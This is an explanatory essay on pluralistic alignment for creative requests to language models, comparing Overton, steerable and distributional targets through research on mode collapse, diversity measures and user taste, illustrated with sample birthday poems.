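# Overton, Steerable and Distributional Pluralism as Targets for Creative Requests to Language Models

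## Three forms of pluralism and what a creative request asks for

Pluralistic alignment is research on how to make one artificial intelligence system serve people who differ in values, opinions and tastes. Most of the work concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which generate text in reply to a written request (a prompt). *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguished three ways a model can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerably pluralistic model faithfully reflects a perspective that someone has specified. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

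They mainly had contested questions in mind, but much of what people ask chatbots for is different. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended English queries from logs of real conversations with GPT-4 and had a second model label them, allowing more than one label per query. Requests for creative content made up 58.0% and brainstorming 15.2%. Someone who wants a poem for a grandmother's eightieth birthday isn't asking about people's opinions, but thousands of different poems would do, and the model has to produce one or a few of them.

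### How a model arrives at one text among many

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pre-training, they train a base model on very large collections of text, especially web pages, to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) stress in *Position* that this training favours statistically plausible continuations, whether or not they are correct or helpful. In an example from Lambert's (2025) *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

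Post-training, the second stage, turns the base model into an assistant. Lambert divides it into three methods: training on examples of instructions with good replies, training on human preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, completed the same words about 2006 with two tidy sentences on Bush and his terms of office. For poems, the preference stage probably matters most, since no program can check whether a poem is good. That stage trains the model to match the average preference of many paid raters, and Sorensen and colleagues object that this treats the differences between people as noise.

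Both kinds of model can give different answers to the same prompt. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the text ends. Each resulting text is a sample. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens; at temperature 1, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. To study variety, researchers send the same prompt many times and compare the samples. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 samples per model and prompt.

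Mode collapse is the tendency of a model to give nearly the same answer each time although many would be valid. The term comes from work on generative adversarial networks, an older type of generative model. Sil Hamilton applied it to chatbots in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) after finding generic, repetitive plots and names in stories from GPT-3.5. Newer models also repeat themselves. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models with prompts as bare as "Write a story", and 51.2% of the stories contained a lighthouse. Post-training is the main suspected cause. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) found that base models did better than their post-trained versions on tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing.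 Researchers disagree about how severe the collapse is. Jiang and colleagues measured similarity of meaning on a scale where 1 means identical, and in 79% of cases the samples from one model for one prompt averaged above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of same-prompt pairs of responses expressing quite different ideas also score above 0.8, because they answer the same prompt. They do not dispute that responses are concentrated, and in their own test 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river.

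### The 2024 definitions

Let x be a query, y a response and M the model. The Overton definition starts from a contrast between two sorts of answer. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or with which the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of a significant part of the population, and a designer may add further restrictions, for safety for example. If R is the set of all pairs of a query and a reasonable answer to it, the window for x is

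W(x) = {y : (x, y) ∈ R}.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic when M(x) = W(x), meaning that its output contains every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one. The output can be a set of responses or a single response that synthesises the whole set.

Sorensen and colleagues define steerable pluralism in terms of a set A of attributes that a model should be able to reflect, such as a shared culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. M(x, a) is the model's response to a query x when conditioned on an attribute a from A. The model is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for every query and every attribute, M(x, a) is consistent with a or follows from it. Many different responses may meet that condition. Where an attribute leaves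 room for disagreement, Sorensen and colleagues suggest that one might then apply an Overton window to what remains.

The third definition needs a population G, the people whom the model is to represent. The model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if, for a given prompt, it is as likely to give any response y as G is. With P for probability, that is

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x) for every y.

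Opinion surveys make this easy to test because they record how often people chose each option. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with human answers to a multinational opinion survey and a personality questionnaire, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when two sets of proportions are identical. On the opinion questions, the distance from the answers of people in the United States was 0.36 for the base version of Google's Gemma 7B and 0.52 for the post-trained version. In nearly every other pair of models, the post-trained version was also further from the human answers. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality questions, where it was unclear which training each version had received.

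"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" describes weaknesses in all three forms. Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which answers count as reasonable, and expert judges are hard to recruit at scale. A bad decision produces false balance between a strong view and a fringe one. Replies must also be long enough to hold several answers. Steerable pluralism requires someone to decide which attributes to permit, and a broad attribute ("write as a Japanese person would") invites stereotype. A distributional model repeats common answers often, even when they are harmful. It also needs a target population, and the right one for a general chatbot is far from obvious. For many open-ended queries, nobody has data on how often people give each response. This lack of data is a severe problem for poems. Two people almost never write the same poem, so P_G(y | x) is close to zero for every complete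 poem, and anyone who applies the definition has to count kinds of poem instead.

### What the framework has to do with creative work

Sorensen and colleagues write that their piece "primarily focuses on surfacing differing ideas, perspectives, and values", though they add that the technical scaffolding could apply to other notions of pluralism. They discuss creative work only briefly. Under steerable pluralism, they list writing assistance and ideation among the tasks that users want to personalise, and they mention creative production as an area where a model might usefully represent several perspectives. In their closing discussion, they suggest that distributional pluralism may be helpful in creative domains, though not in a controlled setting such as customer support. They do not say whose distribution a poem should follow. Their applications of Overton pluralism are advice, help for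 people who check model outputs, and mathematical proofs, but not poems or stories. Later work has largely kept the focus on perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the aim as surfacing defensible perspectives within what is socially acceptable.

The definitions need some adjustment for creative requests. Evidence and agreement decide whether an opinion is reasonable, but neither applies to a birthday poem; the nearest substitute is whether the poem would serve the person who requested it. The rest transfers more easily. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, describes three abilities close to the three pluralisms and takes some of its examples from writing. In-context steerability is the ability to change output probabilities in response to new information in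 the prompt, as when a user wants an email in her own style and supplies samples of it. Valid output coverage means being able to produce the many acceptable outputs, for instance so that a user can pick the most interesting of several stories. Distributional alignment means matching a specific set of target probabilities, which a model can fail to do even with full coverage.

That gap helps explain a warning in the 2024 paper that Overton and distributional pluralism may be at odds within one model. Suppose that of 100 grandchildren writing a birthday poem, 70 write something fond in rhyme, 25 write something comic and 5 write an unrhymed poem about a memory. An Overton model shows every user all three kinds and gives the rare kind as much room as the common one. A distributional model sends each user a single poem, and about 70 users in 100 receive the fond rhyme. A second, cruder conflict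 is that each grandchild writes only one poem, so a model that always replies with three gives a response that the population practically never gives.

### Variety within a response, between drafts and between users

"Diverse" can describe the parts of one response, the several responses one user sees, or the responses different users get. Studies of mode collapse do not always separate these, and their results depend on which one they measure.

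The time metaphors are a good example. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted their 750 responses by what each compared time to, and 132 offered a menu of several metaphors. Five of the 15 models produced most of these menus. Across all responses, the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, a spread equivalent to about six equally common comparisons. Among the 617 responses that committed to one metaphor, it was 1.86, and 26 of the 37 comparisons did not appear. Most of the variety was therefore in the menus, which were shown mainly to users of those five models.

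Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that post-training in general moves variety in this direction. They put debatable questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. The chat model's samples resembled one another more (an average word overlap of 0.36 against 0.17), but they were about eleven times as long and far more often gave both sides of the issue. Little useful information was lost, because what had been spread across several samples now appeared in a single reply. This is good evidence for questions and advice, but it is doubtful that the finding extends to creative work. The test questions included no poems or stories, and while an essay can present two opposed views, a poem has no comparable way to include the alternatives to it. Blending the joke and the solemn tribute would produce a third poem. For a creative request, then,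 the single synthesised response in the Overton definition is mostly unavailable, which leaves a set of separate pieces.

The user may get those pieces in one reply, or one at a time by pressing a regenerate button or typing "give me another". Either way, the benefit is that one person can choose among them.

It is harder to see whether responses differ between users. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) generated 1.1 million poems with 16 models from 70,680 distinct prompts, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral family opened 16.8% of them with "in twilight's hush". A reader who saw only one of these poems would notice nothing wrong, because the repetition is visible only across many poems.

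Overton pluralism concerns the range of content a single user sees, within one response or across drafts, because a user doesn't benefit from variety in poems that only other people see. Steerable pluralism concerns how well each response fits its specification. It produces variety between users only as far as their specifications differ, so a perfectly steerable model could give the same poem to ten people who all type "funny, and it should rhyme". Distributional pluralism concerns how often different kinds of response appear across many responses, so it can't be judged from one poem alone.

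A model cannot distinguish fifty users who send identical words from one user who sends them in fifty fresh conversations, so a distributional model would also vary its drafts for one person, though not reliably. With the 70, 25 and 5 grandchildren above, three independent drafts would all be fond rhymes about 34% of the time and would include all three kinds only about 5% of the time.

### A birthday poem, a story and twenty names

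Take the request "write a short poem for my grandmother's eightieth birthday". A model with the Overton target might reply with a small set, each piece doing the job in a different way:

> Eighty candles on the cake,  
> and each of them for you.  
> We tried to count your kindnesses  
> and ran out of candles too.

> The doctor says to mind the stairs.  
> The doctor's sixty-three.  
> She told him so, and took the stairs,  
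> and beat him down to tea.

> You still write the shopping list  
> on the backs of envelopes.  
> I have kept one:  
> eggs, stamps, ring Joan.

Three poems are hardly the whole of W(x), and any real reply has to settle for a selection.

For the steerable target the user has to supply an attribute. Say she adds that her grandmother taught chemistry, cannot stand sentiment and likes limericks. Now M(x, a) might be:

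> A chemist, on reaching fourscore,  
> Called birthdays a bit of a bore.  
> "It's only a date.  
> I rust at a rate  
> That will see me through twenty years more."

With the distributional target and grandchildren as the population, the likeliest result is the sort of verse that grandchildren mostly write:

> Happy birthday, Grandma dear,  
> You get better every year.  
> Eighty looks so good on you,  
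> Lots of love from all the crew.

Another user who makes the same request might get a joke. The result would be different again if the population were published poets, so it depends largely on which population is chosen.

The most obvious difference between "write a story" and "give me twenty names for a bakery" is the length of the response. The stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected total 12.8 million words, or about 640 words each, so a user offered three alternative stories would have to read nearly 2,000 words before choosing. Three short poems take a minute to read, and twenty bakery names, which fit in a few lines, take even less.

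The users also want different numbers of pieces. The grandchild needs only one poem for the card, though she may like to choose from three. Someone who types "write a story" normally expects one story. The baker asked for twenty names and will use at most one, so variety within the response is part of the task, and twenty plays on the word "crumb" would be a poor answer.

Creative requests also differ in how much the user specifies. The birthday request specifies the occasion, the recipient, her age and the rough length, but includes nothing else about her. The bakery request specifies a trade and a number. The bare story request leaves names, setting and plot to the model's defaults, which is why half of the stories included a lighthouse. Short prompts like these are common, but the logs that Jiang and colleagues used may overrepresent them, since the researchers kept only queries of 15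 to 200 characters. Their data would exclude a request from a novelist who pastes in two chapters and a page of notes on tone, which would give the model far more information for steering.

Repetition between users also matters more for some requests than for others. It is a problem if a model suggests the same name to two bakeries on the same street, but two grandmothers in different towns might never find out that they received the same limerick.

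## Overton pluralism: offering a range of different pieces

An opinion question usually has a small window. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked Americans whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights and found six distinct viewpoints, which a careful reply could state in one paragraph. The window for a birthday poem is far larger. If a four-line poem had ten places where any of three words would do, it would have 59,049 versions, and the condition M(x) = W(x) would require a model to print them all, even though the grandmother would consider nearly all of them the same poem.

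A workable target is a reply with one example of each meaningfully different kind of piece. Let V(x) be the set of valid pieces for a request x, grouped into kinds so that a reader who has one piece of a kind gains little from a second. A reply meets the Overton target if it contains at least one piece of every kind and nothing from outside V(x). Someone has to decide which pieces are valid and which differences between them matter, and both decisions are harder for poems than for opinions.

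### Which pieces are valid

Evidence can't settle whether a poem is a reasonable answer, so the 2024 test depends on whether "significant swaths of the population would agree", presumably that the poem is good. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) require an Overton target to be a set of viewpoints that people have expressed or vouched for, because a varied reply could otherwise include positions that nobody in the relevant population holds. This precaution is sensible for opinions, but a poem isn't flawed just because nobody has vouched for its kind yet.

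Unfamiliar work suffers most from a popularity test. The poem about the shopping list in the previous section doesn't rhyme or mention a birthday, so it could easily lose a vote among grandchildren, though it may be the one that a particular grandmother keeps. Emily Dickinson's first editors smoothed her rhymes and punctuation before publishing her poems in 1890, and a popularity test would favour the same smoothing on a much larger scale. Popularity is still useful, because general taste is a fair guess at the grandmother's when the model knows nothing else about her. That is a reason to put the fond rhyme first in the set, but not to leave the others out.

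The classic alternative is to rely on competent judges. David Hume argued in 1757 that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of critics who have practice, have compared many works and are free of prejudice. Such critics would probably accept the shopping list. But they would be expensive, and they might well reject "Happy birthday, Grandma dear", the kind of verse most grandchildren would want to send. Their verdict seems more relevant to someone who hopes to publish a story than to someone writing a birthday card.

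It may be better to set a lower bar, a quality floor that a piece passes if it does what the user requested. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, had language models write such checklists. For a request for a short love poem with four lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash's three questions were whether the response has the structure of a poem, expresses love, and is exactly four lines long. The attraction of this floor is that strange poems can pass, but very bad ones can too. The floor can be raised, but each increase makes it depend more on somebody's taste. For example, GPT-4o's checklist for a five-sentence story about a boy and his dog included whether the story avoids overused clichés.

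Safety limits are also needed, because a poem that ridicules the grandmother's failing memory could pass any checklist about form. These limits should exclude pieces for being harmful, not for being gloomy or odd. A birthday poem that mentions death belongs in the window, and some people turning eighty would prefer it. On balance, the floor and the safety limits seem the right tests for membership of V(x), and a designer can still use popularity or expert opinion to decide which pieces come first.

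### Which differences count

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) describes functional diversity as difference that matters to the user. Two responses are different if and only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one.

Jain and colleagues accept the idea but object that what counts as a meaningful difference depends on the task. They divide requests into eight categories and define a meaningful difference separately for each.

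| Category | Example request | What makes two responses different |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing; the answers should agree |
| Many right answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | A different correct answer |
| Random generation | Roll a make-believe six-sided dice. | A different random option |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | A different method |
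| Problem or design task with many solutions | Design a room for comfort and low energy use. | A different solution or method |
| Encyclopedia inquiry | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | A different factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Different creative elements |
| Advice or opinions | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | A different view |

Creative elements are things such as tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. A change of vocabulary alone is not enough.

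To check the scheme, they had 22 annotators label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half the annotators worked from a general definition and half from the definition for each pair's category. The pairs covered seven of the eight categories, with 15 pairs each. They left out problems with one solution because several annotators lacked the mathematics. The majority votes of the two groups correlated at 0.90, so the categories mostly match what people notice without help. Agreement between annotators was lowest for creative writing, at 0.74, where random labelling would give 0.5. In the other six categories it ranged from 0.85 to 0.99.

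One of the paper's examples presents two four-line love poems as functionally different. The first is about laughter and spring and the second is about the sea, but both rhyme in couplets, address the beloved directly, and end with a line that begins with "Forever" and mentions the speaker's heart. A user who wants to choose between love poems might reasonably feel that these two are practically the same.

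Automated judges have the same difficulty. Across all seven categories, language models given the category definitions matched the human majority better than simpler measures did. On creative writing, the correlations were 0.87 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A general-purpose measure of difference in meaning reached 0.79 without category definitions, but fifteen pairs are too few to rank the methods.

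The number of kinds in a window depends partly on the counting rule, even if every pair is judged correctly, because sameness doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. Suppose a judge finds a warm poem much like a warm, teasing one, and the teasing one much like an outright joke, but finds the warm poem and the joke different. Jain and colleagues put responses in one group if a chain of matches connects them, so they would count one kind. Zhang and colleagues compare each new response with a random member of each existing group, so they could count one or two, depending on the order of the responses and which members are drawn. This problem arises with poems because they can differ by degrees, unlike the names of capital cities.

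### Instructions for a varied set

The request "give me five different poems" doesn't specify how the poems should differ. Jain and colleagues first have the model classify the request, then add an instruction suited to the category. For creative writing, the instruction is to write several responses that vary in elements such as tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. In a second version, the model writes one piece at a time with its earlier pieces still in the conversation, and each new instruction is to change those elements.

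They tested both versions on 344 requests, 45 of them creative, with five models and five responses per request. In all five models, each version gave more functionally different responses to the open-ended categories than the same method with a generic instruction. On factual questions with one right answer, generic requests for variety (and high temperatures) produced about two different answers on average, at least one of which must have been wrong, but with the category-specific instruction the three commercial models kept to one answer. When asked for a metaphor about time, models reliably compare it to a river. On that request, the specific instruction increased the area that the responses covered on a two-dimensional map of meaning by a factor of 1.7 for GPT-4o, 3.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

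The scores for creative writing are less independent than they look, because the instruction and the definition that the automated judges used both list tone, genre, point of view, theme and structure. A model that turns one thought about Grandma into a limerick, a letter and a detective story has followed the instruction and will probably score well, though a reader may find the same idea in all three.

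Jain and colleagues also dispute the common belief that variety lowers quality, arguing that the trade-off may come from measuring both badly. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality by a reward model (a program that scores responses in imitation of human preferences), GPT-4o's more varied sets scored clearly lower on quality. This difference nearly disappeared when they measured variety by functional diversity and quality by checklists written for each request.

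The first half of the argument is convincing. Vocabulary is a poor measure of variety in poems, since a paraphrase changes the words without giving the reader anything new. The second half is weaker because the checklists require so little. Any four lines of verse about love meet every criterion on Gemini's list, and a response that meets every criterion gets 5 out of 5 under the scoring instructions. One fine poem and four dull ones could therefore score the same as five fine ones. The experiment supports only the claim that asking for different kinds of pieces seldom makes them fall below this minimum standard. The trade-off was also more noticeable in the two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which put only about half of the requests in the right category, compared with about 85% for the commercial models.

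### Merging and listing

A model can offer a range in one blended answer or as separate items. The evidence for blending comes mainly from Lake and colleagues, who found that post-training moves variety from many samples into one long answer. Whether this finding applies to poems depends partly on what they tested. They drew five samples from each version of Llama 2 7B for each of 434 short yes-or-no questions on contested subjects and 50 open-ended requests for information, suggestions or advice. They had removed coding, summarisation, and the writing or rewriting of documents from the open-ended set, partly because their measures of quality did not suit such tasks.

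The evidence that little useful information disappeared comes from ratings by GPT-4. For each base answer in the open-ended set, GPT-4 rated how helpful the answer was and how much of it the chat model's answer already covered. Base answers with a lot of material that the chat model's answer didn't cover tended to be rated unhelpful.

This result is now historical, since the paper dates from 2024 and Llama 2 from 2023. The paper also warns that models above 7 billion parameters might behave differently, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues call its yes-or-no questions unrealistic as a benchmark. The main explanation, that long answers resemble one another because they include everything, cannot account for the GPT-3.5 Turbo results. On the contested questions, that model's samples were even more similar to one another than Llama 2 Chat's (0.45 against 0.36), yet they averaged only 98 words against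 412. However, the comparison included no base version of GPT-3.5, so it can't show what training changed.

Even if the finding holds for questions, it would carry over to poems only if several premises also held for them. The first is that the content survives a change of wording. An argument for nuclear power does, so a reply can give it one sentence and the objection another. Methods for evaluating and training Overton models rely on this. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks crowd responses into small, non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* trains a model to write a list of perspectives, each with a short explanation, followed by a summary for the user. Applied to the shopping-list poem, either method would extract something like "the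 grandmother writes lists on envelopes" and "the speaker has kept one", and a reply could cover both claims without containing any poetry.

Another premise is that the parts don't spoil each other. The case against nuclear power is at least as clear when the case for it stands beside it. But take the comic poem about the doctor and the stairs, and the quiet one about the envelope, and merge them:

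> The doctor wrote to her: mind the stairs.  
> She took them two at a time.  
> I have his letter. On the back,  
> in her hand: eggs, stamps, ring Joan.

The sad ending weakens the joke and takes on some of its humor. The combined poem may be better than either original, but a user who wanted to make the whole table laugh no longer has the funny poem that would have done it.

The finding also depends on the omitted material having little value. In Lake and colleagues' main example, one of the base responses missing from the long answer is a stray block of computer data, which is no loss. The stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected suggest that valuable material can be lost too, since a model that puts a lighthouse in half of its stories leaves out many good settings.

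Finally, a blended answer suits a reader who wants an overview, such as someone who asks a contested question and is better informed for seeing both sides. The grandchild wants one birthday poem to copy onto the card, so a range of poems is useful to her only for choosing it.

A single response can cover a range of poems if the model writes an anthology. This is probably the best form of the Overton target for short pieces. But because an anthology keeps each poem whole, it grows by a full poem for every kind it covers, whereas an essay grows by a sentence or two for every view.

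The other reply is a poem in several voices, which seems to hold different attitudes without blending them. Three grandchildren might speak in turn:

> "She taught me how to whistle."  
> "She taught me how to swear."  
> "The winter I was ill, I woke  
> and she was always there."

This poem contains comedy and tenderness in separate voices, but the third voice changes how the first two sound, which is the point of combining them. The user can't cut the poem down to its comic part without spoiling the rhyme and the turn. A poem in several voices is therefore worth including in the set as one more kind of poem, but it doesn't replace the others. Likewise, a novel can have a funny chapter and a mournful one, but a reader who wanted a funny novel will still notice the difference. Lists of ideas are different because the items, such as bakery names, don't affect one another.

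### Scoring a range

For opinions, Poole-Dayan and colleagues turned the Overton definition into a score, which they use in a benchmark called OvertonBench. The coverage of a response is the share of viewpoints in the window that it represents:

coverage(M, x) = (number of viewpoints in W(x) that M(x) represents) / |W(x)|

Here |W(x)| is the number of viewpoints in the window. To estimate the window, they gave 1,208 people in the United States three of 60 questions each. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' replies represented their perspective. An algorithm grouped people who voted similarly, and each group stood for one viewpoint. A reply covered a viewpoint if the group rated it at least 4 on average.

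In the gun control example, a reply that represents two of the six viewpoints has a coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by its popularity, so if 61% and 5% of participants hold those two views, the reply scores about 0.66. The unweighted version is closer to the Overton idea because it counts a rare view as much as a common one.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. A reply that satisfied only one group per question would have scored 0.169. So in 2025 a single reply still left out most viewpoints, as judged by the people who held them. The shift to comprehensive answers that Lake and colleagues reported was far from complete. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a view as covered if any of the eight models' replies covered it, the score rose to 0.687. Even for opinions, several separate replies covered many more views than one,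 although a user would have had eight times as much to read.

A version for poems would need a different question, perhaps "Would you send this one?" Researchers could show people many birthday poems, group the people by their choices, and check whether a model's set includes a poem for each group. This would measure the range of tastes without letting the largest group decide what is valid. The method would still miss any kind of poem that nobody thought to include. Human data for Overton targets is also scarce. In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani counted 29 papers that tied a form of pluralism to a definite human population, and only four had an Overton target.

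Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a known window. They draw several samples, count how many are functionally different, and estimate how much a user would gain from reading them in order. Their imagined user may stop after any response. After each one, she continues with probability p, which they call patience and set at 0.8. The score for k responses is

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ nᵢ uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to k.

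Here uᵢ is a reward model's estimate of the quality of response i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the response differs functionally from every earlier one and 0 otherwise. The factor pⁱ⁻¹ is the chance that the user reaches response i, and the fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1.

With three poems and p = 0.8, the weights are 0.41, 0.33 and 0.26. Suppose a model writes a fond rhyme rated 8, a second fond rhyme rated 8 and a joke rated 6. The second rhyme adds nothing to the score, so the total is 0.41 × 8 + 0.26 × 6, or about 4.85. If the model instead writes the first rhyme, the joke and a poem about a memory rated 5, the score rises to about 6.56, even though the average quality of the three poems is lower.

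The formula fits somebody who reads for pleasure and enjoys each new story, but it fits the grandchild less well because she will use only one poem. It gives 4.10 to three near-copies of a superb poem worth 10, and 5.00 to three different but mediocre poems worth 5 each, even though she would be better off with the superb one. For her, the value of a set is closer to the value of the best poem she reads before she stops. Variety still helps because nobody knows in advance which poem will suit her, and a varied set is more likely to include a good match.

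Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models on 1,100 requests, including creative writing. In ten samples, GPT-4o gave 2.88 functionally different responses on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76. Both models are now several generations old. The small Llama 3.2 1B gave the most, 6.74, but its utility was only 2.81 because so many of its responses were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the best utility, at 4.63. Requiring each new response to differ from the earlier ones in the conversation easily removed some of the repetition, and three leading models then roughly matched the variety of eight human writers on the benchmark's 100 hand-written prompts. Telling the models to be unique without showing them the earlier responses made little difference.

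Neither the count nor the utility measures coverage in the Overton sense, because neither compares the set with what it could have contained. Ten poems of ten different kinds get the maximum score for variety even if none is the kind the user hoped for.

### What a range costs

The most obvious drawback is length. Five poems take about five times as many tokens as one, and someone has to pay for them and read them. If the model writes the pieces one after another with the earlier ones in its context, it must also process one poem again before writing the second, two before the third, and so on. For a set of five, this adds ten poems' worth of input.

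The pieces may also become shallower. Jain and colleagues limited every generation to 1,024 tokens, so when the model wrote five responses in a single generation, each had about 205 tokens, or some 150 words. That is plenty for a four-line poem but very short for a story, since the stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected ran to about 640 words. A checklist about plot and characters might not reveal the loss, because a 150-word sketch can have both. A larger limit would remove the constraint in this experiment, but developers might still want to keep replies short, and users might still be reluctant to read five full stories.

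Another possible drawback is choice overload, the hypothesis that a larger set of options makes people less willing to choose or less happy with what they chose. The large reviews of it reached different conclusions. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of virtually zero, though individual studies varied widely. *Choice Overload* (Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman, 2015) analysed 99 observations from 7,202 participants and found a significant effect after accounting for the circumstances. Overload was worse when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure of their preferences, or they wanted to spend little effort.

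The two reviews may disagree less than they seem to, since an effect that depends on circumstances can average out to zero. Both are about choices in general, and how far they apply to chatbots is a guess. If the second is right, the user who gains most from a range of poems, because she doesn't know what she wants, is also the most likely to find it a burden. Three short poems are probably not too many, but three long stories are harder to compare and easier to abandon.

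Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't address how much variety users want. Some users specify this in their request. In one request that Jain and colleagues use, a parent who gets anxious when faced with several options asks for a single name for their son.

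## Steerable pluralism: writing to a stated taste

A user who doesn't want to choose from a set can describe the piece she wants, which gives the model an attribute *a* to reflect. In creative requests, that attribute usually combines explicit constraints, such as "fourteen lines", with a taste, such as "wry, never sentimental". The line count is easy to check, but the model has to interpret the taste.

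Suppose the chemist's grandchild asks for that tone and receives:

> You never told us you were proud.  
> You checked our sums in pen.

One reader will find these lines suitably dry, while another will object that they are sentimental because they are a thinly disguised declaration of love. Counting words can't settle this, and for this request only the grandchild's view matters. A piece is faithful to a taste if the person who holds it would accept the piece as the kind of thing she meant. When the target is a published author's style, readers who know the author have to judge instead.

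Many prompts combine requirements that are easy to check with requests for a particular style. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses prompts that set a length of 1,200 to 1,500 words and an exact closing phrase, along with an instruction to mimic a sample's cadence, diction and density of imagery. A model can meet the length and closing-phrase requirements perfectly and still fail to match the style.

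Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of a preference people can put into words. Using stories from a Reddit writing forum, they trained one predictor of readers' votes on program checks and written criteria, such as whether the rhythm holds when someone reads the story aloud, and a second on the same information plus the stories themselves. The first correctly picked the more popular of two stories 66.5% of the time and the second 79.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. Measured as improvement over guessing, the describable criteria captured about 57% of what the second predictor could predict. The true share may be higher. When the researchers removed cues that predict votes without reflecting quality, the second predictor's score fell towards 73%, which would raise the share to about 72% if the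 first predictor's score stayed the same. The method measures preferences shared by a crowd and counts purely personal taste as part of the noise, so it can't show how much of one user's taste she could describe.

### How a taste reaches the model

The quickest way to convey a taste is to write an instruction. This takes a few seconds, but the user has to know her own taste and find words that the model will interpret as she does.

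A user can also show her taste with sample texts instead of describing it. She might give the model three poems she loves, or some of her own emails if she wants it to write as she does. She has to find the samples, and the model has to infer which features matter. Three sad, plain poems about dogs could mean that she likes sadness, plainness or dogs. Post-training can also weaken a model's response to examples.

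Users need no vocabulary to rate earlier outputs. The user picks the better of two drafts, and the system infers her taste from the picks. This takes more reading, though a game can collect choices as people play. In *Rushes*, Xu, Leandro and colleagues recorded 44,226 choices by 8,167 players of AI-generated branching stories, only about five per player.

A stored profile saves the user from repeating herself. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a model lists five distinctive aspects of a participant's writing, and the system adds this summary to later requests for suggestions. But the user may forget that the profile exists, or never learn what it contains.

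Fine-tuning, the most demanding method, continues a model's training on one author's texts, which directly changes the model's output probabilities. It requires a large body of text, some money and a model whose developer permits it. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call it a more heavyweight intervention and also describe memory stores as a way to tailor a model to its user.

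### What readers say they like and what they choose

People state their preferences in instructions and surveys, and reveal them when they choose between texts. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) collected both kinds of preference from 60 people. Each person first answered questions about their reading habits, favourite genres and the importance of 12 qualities, such as rich characters or a surprising plot. They then read 100 pairs of short passages, cut to about 150 words, and chose the better one in each pair. The passages came from old and recent fiction, poems, Reddit stories and a writers' workshop. Three people judged each of the 2,000 pairs, and in 600 of the pairs one passage was by Claude 4 Sonnet or GPT-4.1.

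The readers agreed very little, averaging 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency within each reader, but the passages a reader chose helped predict her other choices, so at least part of it is taste.

Chung and colleagues then compared ways of predicting a reader's choices, where guessing would score 50%. A small language model fine-tuned on 90 of one person's choices predicted the rest with about 75.8% accuracy, and training on 15 choices gave around 70%. The same kind of model, trained on many readers' choices together with their survey answers, scored 54.4% on new pairs from those readers. The researchers conclude that stated preferences are of limited use and advise developers to collect choices where they can, adding that 15 are enough for decent performance.

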